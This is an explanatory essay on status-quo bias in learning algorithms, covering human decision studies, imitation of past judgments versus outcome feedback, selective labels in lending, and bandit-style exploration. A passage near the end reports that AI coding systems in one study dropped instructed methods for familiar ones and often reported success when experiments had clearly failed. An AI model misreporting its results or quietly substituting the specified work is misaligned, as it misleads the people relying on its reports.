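# Status-quo bias in learning algorithms and how outcome feedback corrects it

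## What status-quo bias means for a learning system

A learning algorithm is a computer program that works out its own rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Lenders use such programs to screen applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and the language models behind chatbots learn in a similar way from very large collections of text. Many of the examples record what people did in the past, such as which loans an officer approved or which word a writer put next. A program that learns from such a record tends to repeat it, which is usually what its owners want. But sometimes it repeats an old decision when a different one would have worked better. This tendency is called status-quo bias, a term from research on people.

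### The human bias

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire of decision problems. In one problem, students imagined that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose one of four investments. Some read a neutral version, in which all four options were new. Others read that much of the money was already invested in one of the four and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across the questionnaire, most options drew their largest share of students when they were the status quo and their smallest when another option was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option with a share N of the choices in the neutral version would get about 0.17 + 0.83N as the status quo. By that estimate, an option that half the students would choose in the neutral version would get about 59% as the status quo.

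The choices were hypothetical and unpaid, but the effect has replicated fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the problems with more than 600 American participants and found strong support in all but one, a choice of car colour.

Staying put is sometimes reasonable. The losses from switching can exceed the gains, the alternatives may be uncertain, and a fresh analysis takes time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that a person who has forgotten why they made a choice can still reasonably presume they had a good reason. Their experiments removed most of these reasons for staying put, which is why they call the behavior a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006) make the same distinction in *The Reversal Test*, where they define status-quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo".

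### Training, labels and rewards

A learning algorithm has no attachment to the present, so the human definition of status-quo bias must be changed to fit it. The new definition requires a few terms.

Training gradually changes a program's many adjustable numbers so that its outputs match a set of examples more closely. The resulting program is called a model. Each example comes with a label, the answer that training treats as correct. Some labels are past judgments, meaning recorded human decisions or ratings, such as "loan approved". Training a model to reproduce past judgments or past text is called imitation. Language models begin with imitation of text, where the next word is the label for the words before it.

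A reward, by contrast, is a score for an output the model has already produced. Training on rewards, known as reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a check of the result, such as whether computer code runs, or from a person's opinion of it, in which case the reward is another human judgment.

Continued learning means any updating of a model after its first training. A developer may retrain the model on newer records, fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on selected examples, or apply reinforcement learning.

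### Judgment, outcome and aim

We need to distinguish the past judgment, the outcome and the aim. The past judgment is what somebody decided. The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid. The aim is what the system is meant to achieve, which a recorded outcome may measure well or badly. For a language model that writes software, the past judgments are the code programmers wrote and the ratings they gave, the outcome might be whether new code passes its tests, and the aim is software that does what its users need.

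An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A lender breaks even if 85% of its borrowers repay. Repayment rates would be 90% among salaried applicants and 92% among self-employed applicants. Past loan officers approved 80% of the salaried applicants and only 10% of the self-employed. For simplicity, employment type is the only useful information on the application form, and the lender cares only about repayment.

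| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if given a loan | 90% | 92% |
| Past officers approved | 80% | 10% |
| Model trained on approvals recommends | approve | refuse |
| The aim requires | approve | approve |

A model trained on the approvals estimates the chance that an officer would have approved an applicant, which is 0.80 for the salaried and 0.10 for the self-employed. With a cut-off of 0.5, it recommends approving every salaried applicant and refusing every self-employed one. Meeting the aim requires approving both groups, since both clear 85%, and putting the self-employed first if money is short.

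A routine accuracy check would not reveal the problem. The model agrees with the officers on 80% of the salaried cases and 90% of the self-employed ones. Approving everybody would serve the lender better, but that policy agrees with the officers on only 80% and 10% of these cases, so it looks much worse. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) warns more generally that performance figures can mislead when they are measured against human decisions that can be wrong.

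Status-quo bias in a learner is a systematic pull towards what past practice would have produced, where another output would serve the aim better. The definition deliberately does not require the learner to be irrational. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) analyses a decision maker who repeatedly chooses whether to take a risky option or avoid it, following the mathematically optimal rule. The decision maker may experiment for a while, but after the first "avoid" they see no further outcomes, so their estimate of the risk never changes and they avoid the option forever. Each choice is optimal given the information at the time, even though the risky option may have been better.

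In the invented example, repayment captures the lender's aim perfectly, but real lenders have less accurate measures. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British high-cost lender that judged its loan examiners by short-run default, although the firm's own interest was long-run profit. The lender assigned new applicants to examiners by blind rotation, so the study could compare marginal applicants, those whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. It found no bias against immigrants or older people when it measured short-run default, but substantial bias against both when it measured long-run profit. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much, and marginal older applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones.

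The examiners' decisions closely resembled a rule that minimises short-run default. A model trained on short-run default would therefore probably have reproduced much of the old pattern, even though its labels were facts about borrowers rather than staff opinions. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that lending based on machine predictions of long-run profit would have earned over 21% more per applicant. The estimate is hypothetical because it rests on the loans that the most lenient examiner approved.

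### The changed-history test

An old practice may also persist because it is the better one. To tell whether a learner favours it for that reason or out of bias, one can train the learner on an altered record in which past practice favoured the other option but the evidence about each option's outcomes is unchanged. A flipped recommendation indicates bias.

If the lender's past officers had instead approved 10% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, with repayment rates unchanged, a model trained on approvals would refuse the salaried applicants and accept the self-employed. It would still turn away a group that would have made the lender money. A model trained on complete repayment records would recommend approving both groups under either history. Complete records are a large assumption, because changing who was approved would also change which repayments the lender observed.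 The test is therefore easier to run in a simulation or as a thought experiment than on a lender's own files.

The answer can also move only part of the way toward the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran a similar test on people. Students playing a water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. All of them had the same figures on demand, but they read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. On average, they gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. A difference of 200,000 in the precedent moved the average decision by about 50,000, so the precedent clearly influenced the students, but they were far from copying it.

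The reversal test of Bostrom and Ord, from applied ethics, is related to the changed-history test but varies the proposal rather than the past. They address people who believe that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. If these people believe that lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, and they owe a reason, because only a few of the possible levels can be optimal. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolutionary adaptation, transition costs or an unfavourable balance of risks can be such a reason. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

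The changed-history test has a similar limit when tradition holds real knowledge. Suppose doctors on a hospital ward never prescribe two particular drugs together because older colleagues once saw patients react badly, but no database records those reactions. A model trained on past prescriptions would also avoid the combination. If the history were reversed, its recommendation would flip, as the lender's did. Yet under the real history the model is not biased, because no other recommendation would serve the patients better. The past prescriptions carried evidence about outcomes that was not recorded anywhere else.

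A flip shows that a learner depends on past practice. Calling that dependence a bias also requires reason to think that another output would do better, and that the practice did not contain knowledge missing from the outcome records. Developers do not always check for such knowledge. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), they often discard human knowledge as soon as an observed outcome is available, partly because they believe outcomes are more reliable.

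The test is even less useful when nobody has agreed on an aim. For example, a library might train a system on its past purchases to recommend new ones. Some of the staff want more loans, and others want to preserve local writing. Changing the purchase history would change the recommendations, but there is no "better" purchase to compare them with until the library decides what its collection is for. The library could run the test once for each aim, but it would still have to choose between the aims itself, because outcome data can't settle that choice.

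### Neighbouring problems

Status-quo bias is different from inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions that lets an algorithm generalise beyond its examples, such as a preference for simple rules. Every learner needs some of these assumptions, but they need not favour past practice. The lender's algorithm could have the same preference for simple rules whether it was trained on approvals or on repayments.

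Random error scatters in all directions and shrinks as examples accumulate, but status-quo bias does not shrink. With ten times as many of the officers' decisions, the system would only estimate the 80% and the 10% more precisely. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) make a related point about justice in *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee*. They think people can eventually fix gaps in the data on women and minorities, but a representative record of an unjust society still contains the injustice.

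Unfair treatment of groups often overlaps with status-quo bias. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), for example, examines the bias that a micro-loan approval model inherits from human evaluators, and separates the evaluators' preferences from their mistaken beliefs. But a learner can also keep recommending an outdated treatment that disadvantages all patients equally, and a new rule can treat groups unfairly.

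Distribution shift means that the population or its circumstances change after training, so a rule that used to work stops working. The lender's model, by contrast, is wrong on its first day, even though nothing has changed since training. The two problems can occur together when circumstances change and a learner keeps repeating a practice that was once sound.

### When an outcome can be trusted

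The obvious remedy for the lender is outcome feedback: return the repayment results to the model and update it on them. Whether this works depends on the results. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a measure or model valid if it closely reflects the concept that its designer intends to measure. Outcome validity applies that idea to outcomes. It is the degree to which a recorded outcome tells the truth about the aim, for the cases that matter and independently of the system under judgment. Four questions help to assess it:

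1. Do the records contain the outcome for the relevant cases?
2. Does that outcome measure the aim?
3. Are the entries accurate?
4. Is the outcome independent of the system?

The lender's repayment data is already incomplete. Its officers approved 100 of 1,000 self-employed applicants, so it has no repayment records for the other 900. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Even full coverage does not help if the data record a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the available data show who was re-arrested. As Coston and colleagues point out, research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately but reoffending poorly. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias" for a systematic difference between the outcome experts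 care about and the version recorded in the data.

Errors in recording outcomes can also change a model's decisions. If the lender's clerks booked one in ten of the loans that self-employed borrowers repaid as defaults, perhaps because irregular incomes led to late instalments, the recorded repayment rate would fall from 92% to about 83%. That is below break-even, so a model trained on these records would refuse the self-employed again. In medicine, *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* recommends that outside experts verify diagnoses, or that hospitals follow up with patients, before anyone trains a model on those diagnoses.

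Outcomes are no longer an independent check on a system when its own decisions help cause them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system that starts with unbiased predictions. Each positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by as much. As the model is repeatedly retrained, its predictions drift away from the quantity they were supposed to estimate. After about 10,000 steps, the error settles near +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other. A check against the recorded outcomes would miss this error, because the retrained model predicts those outcomes well. The same feedback loop can arise in lending if a low score leads to a higher interest rate and the larger instalments then cause the predicted default.

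## Learning from past judgments: what imitation keeps and what it averages away

In the invented example, the lender's model gave self-employed applicants a score of 0.10, exactly the share of them that past officers had approved. The two numbers match because of the penalty that training is meant to minimize.

### Why a perfect fit copies past practice

Developers usually train a model that predicts yes-or-no labels to minimise log loss. For each example, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. If the model assigns "approved" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the officer approved and about 2.30 if the officer refused.

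Take a group of applicants whose forms look the same to the model, and let q be the share that officers approved. If the model gives each of them a probability p of approval, the average penalty is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model outputs the officers' approval rate. For the self-employed, the average penalty is 0.33 for an output of 0.10 and 2.28 for an output of 0.92, the rate at which they would repay. Repayment does not appear in the formula, so further training on approvals would never move the model towards the repayment rate.

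With more than two labels, the best probability for each label is still its share of the record. For a language model, the best probability for a next word is the share of similar passages in which that word came next. Real models only approach these probabilities, because their data and flexibility are limited, but there is no particular reason to expect the remaining errors to bring their predictions closer to the aim.

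The lender still has to turn each probability into a decision. If it approved applicants at random, with each applicant's chance equal to their score, it would approve 10% of the self-employed, as its officers did. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would approve none of them, so its decisions would be more extreme than those the model learned from. Language models have a similar setting, called temperature. At a low temperature, a model almost always picks the most probable next word. If 70% of the programs in its training text used one library (a package of ready-made code) and 30% used a rival, the model might choose the first library in nearly every program it wrote.

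### Bias and noise in a judge

Human judgments also vary for reasons unrelated to the case, and imitation treats this variation differently. Suppose an officer rates applicants from 0 to 100. The ratings for self-employed applicants are 10 points too low on average, which is the officer's bias. The errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15, perhaps because of the officer's mood or the previous applicant, and this variation is called noise. The officer's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points.

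A model trained only on a large number of these ratings is more accurate than the officer who gave them, but it keeps the officer's bias. For numerical scores, developers usually minimise the squared error, which leads the model to predict the average rating for each kind of applicant. Averaging cancels out the high and low ratings but leaves all 10 points of bias. With 25 ratings of similar applicants, the leftover noise is 15/√25 = 3 points and the total error is about 10.4. With 100 ratings the total error is about 10.1, and no number of ratings will bring it below 10.

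The noise cancels only if it is unrelated to the model's inputs. If the officer is harsher on Fridays and most self-employed people apply on Fridays, the model will learn to judge self-employed applicants more harshly, whatever day they apply.

With several officers, some of their biases also cancel. An officer who rates a group 10 points too low offsets one who rates it 10 points too high, provided they contribute equally to the data. A bias that all the officers share does not cancel. Imitation therefore removes much of what people disagree about but keeps their shared mistakes, which make up past practice.

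Psychologists tested models of human judgment long before machine learning was common. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. He modeled each clinician by fitting a weighted sum of the test scores to that clinician's judgments. On average, the clinicians' judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31.

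The gain is small, and it may owe little to the clinicians' expertise. Robyn Dawes reviewed the same data in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Formulas with random weights, each given a sensible plus or minus sign, averaged 0.30, and a formula that weighted every score equally reached 0.34. Consistency seems to have mattered more than the weights a clinician used. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46 on new cases, so changing the training label helped far more than removing the noise from clinicians' judgments. Those diagnoses were also professional judgments, so the figure measures only agreement with them.

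### Testing "bias in, bias out"

People often summarise the danger of learning from past decisions as "bias in, bias out". As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who made the past decisions were biased.
2. The model's training data carry that bias.
3. Training passes the bias on to the model.
4. Using the model will therefore be no better than keeping the people.

Bias in people's past judgments can be hard to establish. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out, in discussing American discrimination law, that a gap between groups may come from the decision rule or from real average differences, such as those that unequal schools create. Decision makers may also hide their reasons or not know them. With a model, an investigator can at least change one feature of an applicant and see whether the decision changes.

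Whether the data carry the bias depends heavily on the label, which is the outcome the algorithm learns to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", an algorithm that scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from data. A person has to choose the label for the trainer. An employer hiring salespeople could choose past hiring decisions or the revenue each person later brought in, and the two labels could produce very different screeners. Human bias can enter through this choice even if every entry in the data is accurate.

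Bias in the other information about an applicant may do less damage than bias in the label. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. If the label is later college grades and the algorithm can see race, it can learn that these students do better than their letters suggest and adjust for it. An algorithm trained to copy past admissions decisions would not learn this adjustment unless the admissions officers had already made it.

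A model trained to predict biased decisions will learn their bias, by the log-loss argument. A model trained on outcomes may not, if people's bias only affected who was selected, a case that Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth analyse in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2019). A decision maker who is biased against a group will accept only its strongest members, partly on qualities that the model cannot see. The lender's officers might have approved only the self-employed applicants who impressed them in conversation, and these might have repaid at 97%, although the whole group would repay at 92%. A model trained on those repayments would rate the group too highly. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their baseline model, the more biased the decision maker is against a group, the more the algorithm favours it.

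The last step is to compare the model with the people it would replace, and a biased model can still make better decisions than they do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions estimating that ranking defendants by predicted risk could in principle allow 42% fewer people to be jailed with no increase in crime. That gain came from predicting outcomes. A model that only copied judges would keep the bias they share and, if it used a cut-off, might apply that bias more rigidly than they did.

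### When inconsistent recruiters help the learner

Noise in people's choices can cancel out, but it also sometimes leads them to try an option that their bias would normally rule out. The outcome then enters the data. Cowgill's (2020) *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* builds a theory of hiring on this idea.

In his basic model, a recruiter can interview only one of two types of candidate. Type 1 is more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter has a hidden taste for type 0. Random influences such as mood occasionally outweigh that taste, so the recruiter picks type 1 with probability q, where q is at most one half. The training data record whether each candidate received an offer. Candidates who failed the interview and candidates who weren't interviewed both count as "no offer".

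Suppose type 1 candidates pass 60% of interviews and type 0 candidates pass 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the amount of noise matters:

| | Very consistent recruiter | Noisier recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Picks type 1 | 20% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Type 1 candidates with an offer | 12% | 24% |
| Type 0 candidates with an offer | 24% | 18% |
| Model trained on offers prefers | type 0 | type 1 |

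Both recruiters are biased and usually make the worse choice. The noisier recruiter picks type 1 often enough for its higher pass rate to show in the data, and the model then picks type 1 every time. The consistent recruiter picks type 1 20% of the time, but the resulting model does worse and never picks it. If the label had been the recruiter's choice instead of the offer, both models would have preferred type 0.

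An earlier version of the work, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), notes that when developers pay experts to label their data, the experts may be too consistent for a learner to discover their mistakes. Cowgill thinks it unlikely that bias will be removed completely and more plausible that it will be reduced. He also says deliberate experimentation is far more efficient than relying on people's quirks.

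He tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company first trained an algorithm on past résumés to predict who would pass its interviews. Then, in randomly chosen cases, the algorithm overrode the experienced screeners and decided who got an interview. The interviewers did not know who had selected each candidate.

Candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came largely from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral, an elite degree or earlier work experience. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest for candidates whom recruiters had rarely chosen but judged inconsistently.

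The random overrides make this good evidence that the algorithm selected better than the screeners. The evidence for the role of noise is less direct, because the experiment didn't randomly vary how noisy the recruiters' judgments were. Interview results are also human judgments, so an algorithm trained on them could learn the interviewers' tastes. The productivity results suggest that this algorithm learned more than that, at least at this company.

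Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by its internal weights. An algorithm may subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the human screeners penalised them more. A simple linear formula fitted to the algorithm recovered 70% to 90% of its productivity benefit. This fits the older finding that a few consistently applied weights can outperform an experienced judge.

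### Human biases in language models

Language models imitate text from a huge number of writers. One writer's odd mistake has little effect, but a habit that most writers share will be common in the training text. Reinforcement learning later changes the model, so a bias in a finished chatbot may not come from the text. Most experiments measure the bias without tracing its origin.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias, the preference for doing nothing whatever the result. Doing nothing leaves the default in place, so omission bias often has the same effect as status-quo bias. In one of the paper's 218 scenarios, a friend can euthanise a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend will do it only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell him. In the second, the friend will do it unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop him.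 A model that answers "no" both times chooses inaction twice, but the deer is euthanised only in the second version. As in the changed-history test, the default changes while the possible outcomes stay the same.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
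| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each family, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the least, but it showed the opposite inconsistency in 23% of the scenarios, choosing action in both versions. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which moral theories disagreed. The models averaged about 30% on this set and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

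There is less evidence on status-quo bias itself. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a range of human biases. It groups status-quo and omission bias with other errors of judgment, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and gives its main results for the group. The models answered each question with and without a detail that tends to bias people. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the detail moved the average answer by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These averages pool 30 kinds of bias, so they don't show how strong status-quo bias is. Instructing the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts made the judgment errors slightly worse overall.

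A third experiment did control where the bias came from, but through the prompt rather than through training. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In some prompts they wrote that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and in others they wrote the reverse. The models then chose between a lottery and a sure payment, and they accepted the payment more often when it was in the currency people preferred. The effect was smaller, but still present, when following people's preference meant giving up half the expected value.

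In a second version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount if the two currencies were equal, so the choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits by about as much as before. In another test, the models read about people who either avoided or accepted risky bets, and tended to do the same. Whether the reported experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference.

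Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. With no abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's ratio differed in the same direction but much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, a description of a human error led the models to repeat it. If training works similarly, text that documents a bias could strengthen that bias in a model, even if the writer meant it as a warning.

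The bias also depends on how the bets are presented. When GPT-4o answered them all together instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where copying it cost nothing.

### Familiar defaults and missing failures

A model can also choose a familiar option despite a direct instruction to do otherwise. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted after review by three AI systems and one person.

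The coding models kept falling back on popular tools. One was told to search for the newest version of a library but installed a well-known version without searching. The models also used an outdated command for a cloud-computing service, contrary to their instructions and the current documentation. When something broke, they often attributed the problem to the library and went back to the familiar version. In one project, the plan was to combine two methods in a new way. After the program hit time limits with 1% of its training steps complete, the coding model replaced the combination with a simpler standard technique.

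A standard tool is often a sensible choice, but here the instructions specified something else, and replacing the new method made it impossible to test whether that method worked. Trehan and Chopra attribute the models' use of familiar tools to training data, but their study cannot isolate that cause. They ran only a few projects, without controlled comparisons. They also saw the models lose track of earlier decisions during long tasks, and a model that had lost track of its instructions would also fall back on common tools.

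Most of the models in these four studies date from 2024 or 2025. The newest in the main results are the two fairly small Qwen3.5 models, which Lee and colleagues accessed in May 2026. The main results include no flagship model released in 2026, so they don't show whether the most capable current systems have these biases. Huang and colleagues list reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for future work.

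Newer models may follow instructions better, but they still learn from a record that leaves out most failures. Published papers describe the version of a method that finally worked. Trehan and Chopra point out that these papers rarely include the abandoned attempts or the sources a researcher read and decided to ignore. They quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro on open problems and found that models are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods". Sawhney and Sellke are not surprised by this, since mathematicians seldom write down why an obvious strategy fails.

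Suppose researchers try a familiar method 100 times and it works 20 times. They try a new method five times and it works twice. The new method has the higher success rate, 40% against 20%, although five attempts are too few to be sure. If they publish only their successes, the literature contains 20 papers on the familiar method and two on the new one. A model that imitates this literature will give the familiar method a probability of 20/22, or 91%. It can't recover the success rates, because every paper it has seen reports a success.

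More papers of the same kind would not help, because they would leave out failures too. The learner needs records of failed attempts, or it needs to try the methods and observe the results. Trehan and Chopra recommend logging everything an AI research system does, partly for this reason. But their own systems often reported success when an experiment had clearly failed, so a log of the AI's own reports could omit failures just as published papers do. They advise evaluating the raw output of the experiments instead.

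## Outcomes that are never observed

When a lender refuses an applicant, there is no repayment or default to record, so more careful record-keeping would not help. This is a harder problem than the failed experiments that published papers leave out, because somebody could have written down the results of those experiments.

### What the accepted cases leave out

Let D be 1 if the lender approves a loan and 0 if it refuses, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. Every applicant has a value of Y, but the lender sees it only when D = 1. This is the selective-labels problem. Courts and employers have it too, because a court sees how a defendant behaves on bail only if a judge grants it, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them.

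The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with application form X would repay. A model trained on the lender's repayment records instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of repayment among applicants with that form whom an officer approved (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

Testing the model on more of the same records does not reveal the difference. The model's true error rate is a weighted average:

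error = P(D = 1) × error among the accepted + P(D = 0) × error among the refused

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that as the data grow, the measured error approaches the error among accepted applicants, which need not equal the error among all applicants. In the invented example, the officers approved 100 of 1,000 self-employed applicants. Suppose 92 of the 100 repaid. A model that predicts repayment for everyone then has a measured error of 8%. Its true error is 0.8% if all 900 refused applicants would have repaid, and 90.8% if none would have. With ten times as many applicants, this range would be just as wide if the officers still approved only one in ten.

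Unobserved outcomes also matter to regulators, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured on observed outcomes may be overstated for the people who matter most, such as defendants who were denied bail but would not have reoffended.

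### Why experience can make people overconfident

People also learn mostly from the cases they accepted. By the 1970s, studies had found that clinicians' predictions often had little validity and sometimes none, yet experts remained confident in their judgment. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth explained this confidence partly by how cases are selected and treated.

Bad judgment is hard to detect when outcomes are observed only for the selected options, because they can't be compared with the outcomes of the rejected ones. A manager may believe she has an eye for talent when her choices are no better than random. If 80% of all applicants would do well in the job, about 80% of her hires do well. She takes this as evidence of her skill because she never sees that the applicants she rejected would have done equally well.

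Treatment can make the manager's judgment look even better. Suppose she trains the people she hires, which raises their success rate to 90%. Her hires now do better than the pool they came from, although her choices contributed nothing. In Einhorn and Hogarth's account, more experience of this kind strengthens her confidence, because she sees more successes but never sees which of the people she rejected would have succeeded.

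### How ten borrowers can shut out a group

A learner can also underestimate a group's repayment rate, and selective labels then prevent the error from being corrected. Suppose the lender has records for only ten self-employed borrowers, and its learner approves a group only if at least 85% of the group's observed borrowers repaid. The true repayment rate is still 92%, but the learner will reject the group if two or more of the ten failed to repay.

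The chance that all ten repay is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. The chance that exactly nine repay is 10 × 0.08 × 0.92⁹, or about 38%. That leaves a 19% chance that eight or fewer repay, in which case the learner stops lending to the group and never receives the evidence that would correct its estimate. With 100 borrowers on record, the chance that the observed repayment rate falls below 85% is about 0.6%.

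The learner can still reject a group that passes the first check. If the learner checks again after ten more loans, the total chance that it has rejected the self-employed by then is about 21%.

A learner that overestimates a group's repayment rate tends to correct the mistake. A group that truly repays at 80% has a 38% chance of producing nine or ten repayments from its first ten loans. The learner would approve this group, make more loans, and see the observed rate fall. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They argued that learning by repeating successes creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options.

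The lender's learner has this bias even though it trains on real repayments instead of officers' approvals. Past practice still affects it by determining how many records each group has. The officers made many loans to salaried applicants, so a few chance defaults can't make the learner reject that group. If the officers had favoured the self-employed, salaried applicants would have fewer records and a higher risk of rejection.

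*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go wrong even without bad luck. In its example, every applicant would repay, but the starting model accepts only a distinctive 10% of them. Retraining on those repayments pushes the model's single adjustable number to its highest permitted value, which gives the other 90% their lowest possible ratings. With repayment records for every applicant, retraining would have moved the number to zero and the model would have accepted everyone.

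### When a losing loan is worth making

Computer scientists study this problem with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown payout rates and sees only the result of the machine they chose. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the machine with the highest estimated payout, can abandon the best machine after a few unlucky pulls and never return to it. Picking the option that looks best now is called exploitation, and choosing an uncertain option partly to learn its outcome is called exploration.

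Exploration can pay even when the next loan has an expected loss. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £150 and a default costs £850, which gives the 85% break-even rate. Eight of the first ten self-employed borrowers have repaid. Before making those loans, the lender thought the group's true repayment rate was equally likely to be 92% or 75%. The ten results lower the chance that it is 92% to about 34%. The next borrower then has about an 81% chance of repaying, and the expected loss is £41, so a greedy lender stops lending to the group.

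A more patient lender could make 100 more loans and would then nearly always know which rate is correct. If the rate is 75%, this trial loses £10,000 on average and the lender then stops. If it is 92%, each loan earns £70 on average, so the next 1,000 loans, including the trial, earn £70,000. The expected gain is about £17,500, compared with nothing if the lender refuses everybody.

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) derives the best policy for a lender facing applicants it cannot tell apart. If the lender values future rewards somewhat less than present ones, it should accept everyone until the evidence crosses a threshold, then stop accepting applicants. The threshold is lenient at first and approaches the ordinary break-even rate as evidence accumulates. Like the decision maker in *Rationally Biased Learning*, a lender who follows this policy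 can permanently reject a good group after enough bad luck. If the lender cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, the best policy keeps some chance of accepting an applicant, whatever the evidence so far.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Wei's calculation becomes much harder when applicants differ in many ways. A common shortcut is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks each option by an optimistic estimate of its value. For a single group of borrowers, a simple version is

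score = p̂ + 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed repayment rate and n is the number of loans. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With eight repayments from ten loans, p̂ is 0.80 and the bonus is about 0.25, so the score is well above 0.85 and the lender continues. After ten loans it would stop only if five or fewer borrowers had repaid. For a group with a true rate of 92%, the chance of that is about 0.06%, compared with 19% under the greedy rule.

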